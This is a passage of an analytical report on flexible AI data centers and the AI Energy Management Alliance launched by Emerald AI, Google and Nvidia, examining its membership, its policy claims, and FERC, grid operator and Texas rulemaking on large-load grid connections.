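A ceiling can still make a site look more flexible than it is. Senga and colleagues write that data centers typically run at around 80 percent of capacity. An operator that promises to keep a 100-megawatt site below 80 megawatts may therefore have to do almost nothing. The promise does protect the grid, because it rules out the other 20 megawatts, but it shouldn't count as a 20 percent cut in actual demand. Developers could exploit the difference by asking for more capacity than they need and offering to give some of it up.

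Before planners approve a connection, they also need to know how the site will behave. In the CSIS article, Arushi Sharma Frank, the Emerald AI adviser, writes that planners won't grant transmission service based on flexibility they can't verify. She proposes published standards, binding contracts and live data from the site. These requirements would expose a product that didn't work, so her interest in the outcome doesn't weaken the proposal. Regulators would still have to decide who owns the meter, how often it sends data and what a data center pays when it exceeds its limit.

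## Why did Emerald AI help launch the alliance, and what does it ask for?

Emerald AI's software is most valuable to a data center that can connect to the grid sooner by using it, but few utilities offer earlier connection in return. To sell the software widely, the company needs regulators and grid operators to change their rules. On September 16, 2026, three weeks after announcing its $150 million funding round, it launched the AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA) with Google and Nvidia to campaign for that change.

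### The older AEMA

The alliance revives the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, which had the same initials. According to Heatmap News' *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026), the older group began in 2014 and promoted demand response for large electricity customers. Sivaram told reporters two days before the launch that the older group had become largely inactive. The revived alliance's new executive director is Frank Lacey, an energy industry executive, according to Stan's *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (2026).

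The purpose has changed along with the name. Demand response usually pays customers who are already connected, whereas the new alliance mainly wants to get waiting data centers connected sooner. Sivaram called it the only trade group "laser focused on flexible AI data centers". That is true only in a narrow sense, because another coalition, which Emerald AI had joined in July, promotes flexible demand together with on-site power.

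Emerald AI is by far the smallest of the three founders, but Sivaram made much of the alliance's public case, at the press briefing and in an article for Fortune. Tyler Norris, who spoke for Google, led the Duke study behind the 100-gigawatt estimate, so the alliance's best-known number comes from a study led by one of its own representatives.

### Who belongs to it

Sivaram writes that the alliance launched with 18 member companies, while Harder counts 20 companies and organizations. Stan lists 18 launch partners and three founders, or 21 members. Sivaram's figure therefore leaves out the founders. Harder's is one short of Stan's total, perhaps because a partner joined late.

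| Type of member | Names |
|---|---|
| Founders | Emerald AI, Google, Nvidia |
| AI and chips | Anthropic, Analog Devices |
| Utilities and power producers | AES, Constellation, National Grid, NRG, RWE |
| Batteries, on-site power and flexible demand | Calibrant Energy, Fluence, Verrus, Voltus |
| Grid software | Camus, Encoord, GridUnity, Splight |
| Others | ClearPath, Generate Capital, PassKey |

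Several members already had ties to Emerald AI. National Grid and RWE are investors, and AES and Constellation joined its March partnership on power plants for flexible data centers. But the alliance also includes Verrus and Voltus, which sell alternatives to Emerald AI's method of slowing computing jobs.

Google is the only one of the biggest cloud companies among the launch partners, and Digital Realty, which is building Aurora, isn't on the list. None of the partners is a regional grid operator, although Parker writes that the alliance brings together regional grid operators as well as companies. The list also doesn't include a consumer advocate, although lower household bills are central to the alliance's public case.

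### The argument in Fortune

Sivaram opens his article by recalling a conversation two years earlier with the president of a large public power utility. The president told him that every data center in the queue wanted electricity immediately, from an expensive grid built to guarantee power at all hours. The president felt that utilities and communities had to serve as "foot soldiers" of the AI buildout. Sivaram thought data centers could take on some of that work themselves. He doesn't name the president, but the utility could be Salt River Project, whose president now advises Emerald AI.

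The rest of the article makes a chain of claims, some much better supported than others:

| Claim | Support in the article | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| The grid has idle capacity most of the time | Average use of 50% | Evidence, though without a source |
| Data centers can cut their use in the worst hours | Google's demand response, six demonstrations and the plans for Aurora | Evidence for some sites and small clusters, forecast for Aurora |
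| The existing grid has room for 100 gigawatts of them | The estimate alone | Model that leaves out power lines |
| Flexible data centers should connect sooner | Long waits under current rules | Proposal that depends on the claims above |
| Other customers' rates would fall | The Brattle estimate | Model of one imaginary utility |
| Off-grid data centers would raise everyone's costs | Competition for turbines and transformers | Economic reasoning without figures |
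| Faster connections would help America compete with China | None | Forecast |

The best evidence that large data centers can be flexible comes from Google rather than Emerald AI. Harder reports that Google has agreements with utilities covering 1 gigawatt of demand it can reduce when needed, about 5,000 times the estimated power of Emerald AI's largest demonstration cluster. This figure is contracted capacity, so it doesn't show how often Google has cut its use or by how much. Google also designs its own chips and software, which smaller data center owners can't easily do.

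Sivaram's claim about bills has some outside support from Abraham Silverman, a Johns Hopkins researcher and former general counsel of New Jersey's utility regulator, who has no part in the alliance. Silverman told Heatmap News that consumers' savings would be "enormous" if the grid had "effective flexibility", because the hottest and coldest days create the need for extra transmission lines. His comment supports the direction of Sivaram's claim, but the savings he describes depend on the flexibility being effective.

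Sivaram's argument against off-grid data centers is reasonable, but it also applies to some of the alliance's own proposals. He says that private power systems compete with the public grid for the same scarce turbines and transformers. Yet he also lists on-site generation as a way for data centers to become flexible, and a data center that buys a gas turbine for the 50 hours when the grid is most strained still uses one of those scarce turbines. Batteries and slower computing avoid this problem. He argues more convincingly that a flexible data center helps pay for the grid as a large customer, while one that never connects pays nothing toward it.

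The claim about China is the weakest. Sivaram doesn't compare connection times in the two countries or estimate how much computing America loses because of its queues. Long waits surely delay some data centers, but leadership in AI also depends on chips, researchers and money. Sivaram probably makes the claim mainly for the audience in Washington. FERC, the federal energy regulator, likewise described faster power as critical to "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" when it issued its June orders.

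### What the alliance wants

The main request is for regulators to offer faster and larger grid connections to data centers that commit to being flexible. Parker sets out four principles for doing this:

- **Obligations before connection.** A data center and its utility should agree in advance on how the site will ride through brief voltage dips, when it must cut its power use and what it will do in an emergency.
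- **Common standards.** Sites should use the same technical requirements, performance measures and rules for sharing operating data.
- **Faster pathways.** Customers with credible and verifiable commitments should get quicker connections, adjusted for the risk they pose.
- **Costs that match effects.** Charges for a connection should reflect both the costs a data center causes and the benefits it brings, such as an upgrade the utility no longer needs.

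Setting obligations early helps both sides. A developer can design the batteries and controls before ordering equipment, and its lenders can estimate how often the site will lose power. The utility can include the promised cuts in its connection study, which is when it decides whether to build a new line.

The alliance also calls itself technology-neutral. It wants rules based on what a site delivers, whether the site uses software, batteries or generators. This is the right approach for the public, since a substation's temperature depends on the power flowing through it, however the site manages that power. The approach also allows competitors to belong to the same alliance.

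However, it doesn't settle whether a data center can count reductions made by other customers. Parker describes the service "a facility can deliver", but Voltus provides relief by reducing other customers' demand. Its product wouldn't qualify under rules that count only reductions at the data center's own meter. But if reductions anywhere in the region count, a data center could get a fast connection without relieving the line that serves it. A good rule would probably accept outside reductions for a regional shortage of power plants but not for a local bottleneck.

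*Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the alliance will start with best practices that developers can adopt before they turn on new sites. It then wants to standardize how operators measure flexibility. EPRI's five classes would be an obvious starting point, though Parker doesn't mention them.

### "Verifiable and enforceable"

Sivaram told Harder that a data center's flexibility must be "verifiable and enforceable" before the data center gets a better connection. This condition protects the public more than any of the four principles, because without it a developer could move up the queue by promising flexibility it didn't have to deliver.

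It is also sensible to apply this condition to Emerald AI's own statements. Sivaram told Blum that in tests and pilots, customers' critical tasks "kept chugging along at 100% performance". In London, the top-priority jobs averaged 98.8 percent during the ten-hour cut, and one high-priority job in another run fell to about 96 percent. These results are good and only slightly below his claim, but a contract should use the measured figure.

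The published principles don't explain how to enforce a commitment. They set no minimum size for a cut, no penalty for missing one and no rule on who owns the meter. Silicon Valley Power enforces commitments by controlling the breaker, which is about as strong as enforcement can be. The alliance members' willingness to accept that everywhere would be a good test of how seriously they take the condition.

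### What federal regulators ordered in June

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting customers of 20 megawatts or more. One of his principles would have charged them the full cost of any network upgrades they needed. FERC instead issued six orders on June 18, 2026, one for each regional grid operator it oversees. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, write that the orders did less than the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

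FERC preliminarily found that the operators' tariffs, their official rates and terms of service, appear unjust and unreasonable because they don't deal adequately with large customers. Each operator had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's summary, *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), FERC also told operators to consider interim or non-firm service that would give customers access while utilities build the upgrades.

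Sivaram writes that FERC directed the operators "to make room for" customers who limit their power draw in return for faster connections. FERC did favor that direction, but this wording makes its orders sound more final than they were. Foley & Lardner's legal summary, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, explains that the orders changed no tariff and prescribed no particular rules. An operator could still argue that its existing rules were adequate.

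It would have been taking a risk, though. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," he added.

Two regions already had something close to what the alliance wants. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, has a conditional service that lets large customers connect on non-firm terms for up to seven years. In PJM's region, FERC set terms on June 18 for interim and non-firm services for data centers located beside power plants. So the alliance is asking regulators to extend an existing idea.

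### What happened after June

The operators could ask for up to 90 extra days to prepare their proposals. The original deadline was August 17, and most filings arrived around November 16, which is consistent with a 90-day extension.

Before then, the alliance's cause had a setback in PJM's region. On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's separate plan for large customers, including an interim service and rules for data centers that bring their own new capacity. The main objection, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, was that PJM's plan to curtail large customers without matching new generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. The rejected plan seems to be the framework that PJM's board had approved earlier, so the large practical test it might have provided won't happen in that form.

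The rejection doesn't rule out the alliance's proposal, because PJM wanted to impose curtailment on customers who didn't bring new generation, whereas the alliance wants customers to volunteer for it in return for a faster grid connection. But the decision shows why federal rules won't be enough. Van Ness Feldman notes that states still regulate retail sales to large customers and the siting of their projects. This helps explain why the alliance, according to Sivaram, will campaign in state capitals as well as Washington.

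In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and more transparent costs. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five filings on November 19. Ten days later, Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter, wrote that all six operators had filed. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such proposals, so the first decisions could come in January 2027.

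Data centers may also face new obligations. In November, PJM and NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, each sent FERC proposals on reliability requirements for large computing sites, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. One concern is that large customers could destabilize the grid when they transfer their load, for example by switching to backup power. If FERC makes such requirements mandatory, data centers will have to meet them whether or not they join the alliance or get a faster connection.

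The alliance seems to have made no widely reported move between its launch and early December. The operators made their filings in response to FERC orders issued three months before the alliance existed, so it can't take credit for the filings.

### Texas

FERC's June orders don't apply to most of Texas, where the state utility commission sets the rules. Sivaram writes that ERCOT "is finalizing rules letting controllable data centers connect sooner". He probably means the details of the scheme the commission approved on June 18, which gives large customers early access to the grid if they accept curtailment.

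Texas is further along than most regions under FERC because its regulator has already accepted the basic trade. The rules could also affect many projects because the Texas queue is large. Much will depend on how often local lines fill up. A data center near a congested line might lose power for several hundred hours a year, far more than the 50 to 200 hours in Emerald AI's usual case. At that level, batteries would generally be cheaper than stopping chips if each cut was short.

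### Whose interests the rules would serve

Emerald AI would benefit directly. Blum describes its product as a "fast pass" to the grid, which is worth little unless utilities offer faster connections. In a June 2026 policy presentation, the company called flexibility "the key solution" for getting data centers power now. Nvidia would sell more chips, Google could open data centers sooner, and the battery and software companies would gain customers. All the members have a financial reason to support the rules, though they may disagree about the details.

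Other customers can also benefit if a data center uses spare capacity, pays its share of the grid's costs and reliably cuts its use at peak times. The company's profit and the public's savings both come from an upgrade that the utility doesn't have to build, so how much the public benefits depends on how the rules divide that saving.

In its orders, for example, FERC calls for standard agreements with a minimum payment toward the grid for each large load. Its preliminary view is that the payment should depend on how many megawatts of transmission service the customer requests. Suppose the 200-megawatt data center from the first section requests 100 megawatts of firm service and 100 megawatts of non-firm service. If only the firm half counts, it pays half as much as an ordinary data center of the same size, although it uses the same lines in nearly every hour of the year. If all 200 megawatts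 count equally, it gets no discount for helping the utility avoid an upgrade.

Both outcomes seem wrong, and a fair price lies somewhere in between. The alliance's principle that costs should reflect "actual system impacts and benefits" would allow almost any price in that range. The alliance's members will argue for a low price, so consumer advocates need to take part in setting it.

The fast lane could also be unfair to customers who can't be flexible. A hospital or a factory with a continuous process may have applied first but have no work to postpone. Even if flexible data centers use only capacity that would otherwise sit idle, they still compete with these customers for transformers and for engineers to study their connections, both of which are in short supply. Regulators could deal with this by studying flexible projects separately and charging them for the extra staff.

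Performance measures can also bias the rules, even if they are nominally technology-neutral. A limit on power drawn at the main meter lets a data center comply with any equipment it likes. A rule that requires detailed data on computing jobs, or constant small adjustments throughout the day, would favor software like Conductor. Some grids may need those features, but Emerald AI shouldn't decide which ones do.

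### What the public thinks

The alliance launched at a bad time for the industry. Harder reports that in a poll released the same day by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, 84 percent of Americans said they were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. More than half were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Seventy-nine percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans supported making developers pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need.

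The alliance has a reasonable answer to the last demand, since if a data center needs no upgrade, its neighbors don't have to pay for one. The alliance will have more trouble explaining why such a data center should also get a discount. Sivaram admitted to Harder that power-flexible data centers are "a wonky topic".

Harder describes a growing backlash over both prices and the resources data centers use. Flexibility can help with bills, but it does little about water use, and running generators during peaks makes local air worse. The savings are also spread across all of a utility's customers, so under Brattle's estimate, a household living with a data center's noise and construction would save about $5 a month, the same as one at the other end of the utility's territory. A faster grid connection doesn't help a developer if the town refuses to allow the building, so the industry will probably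 have to offer host communities something more.
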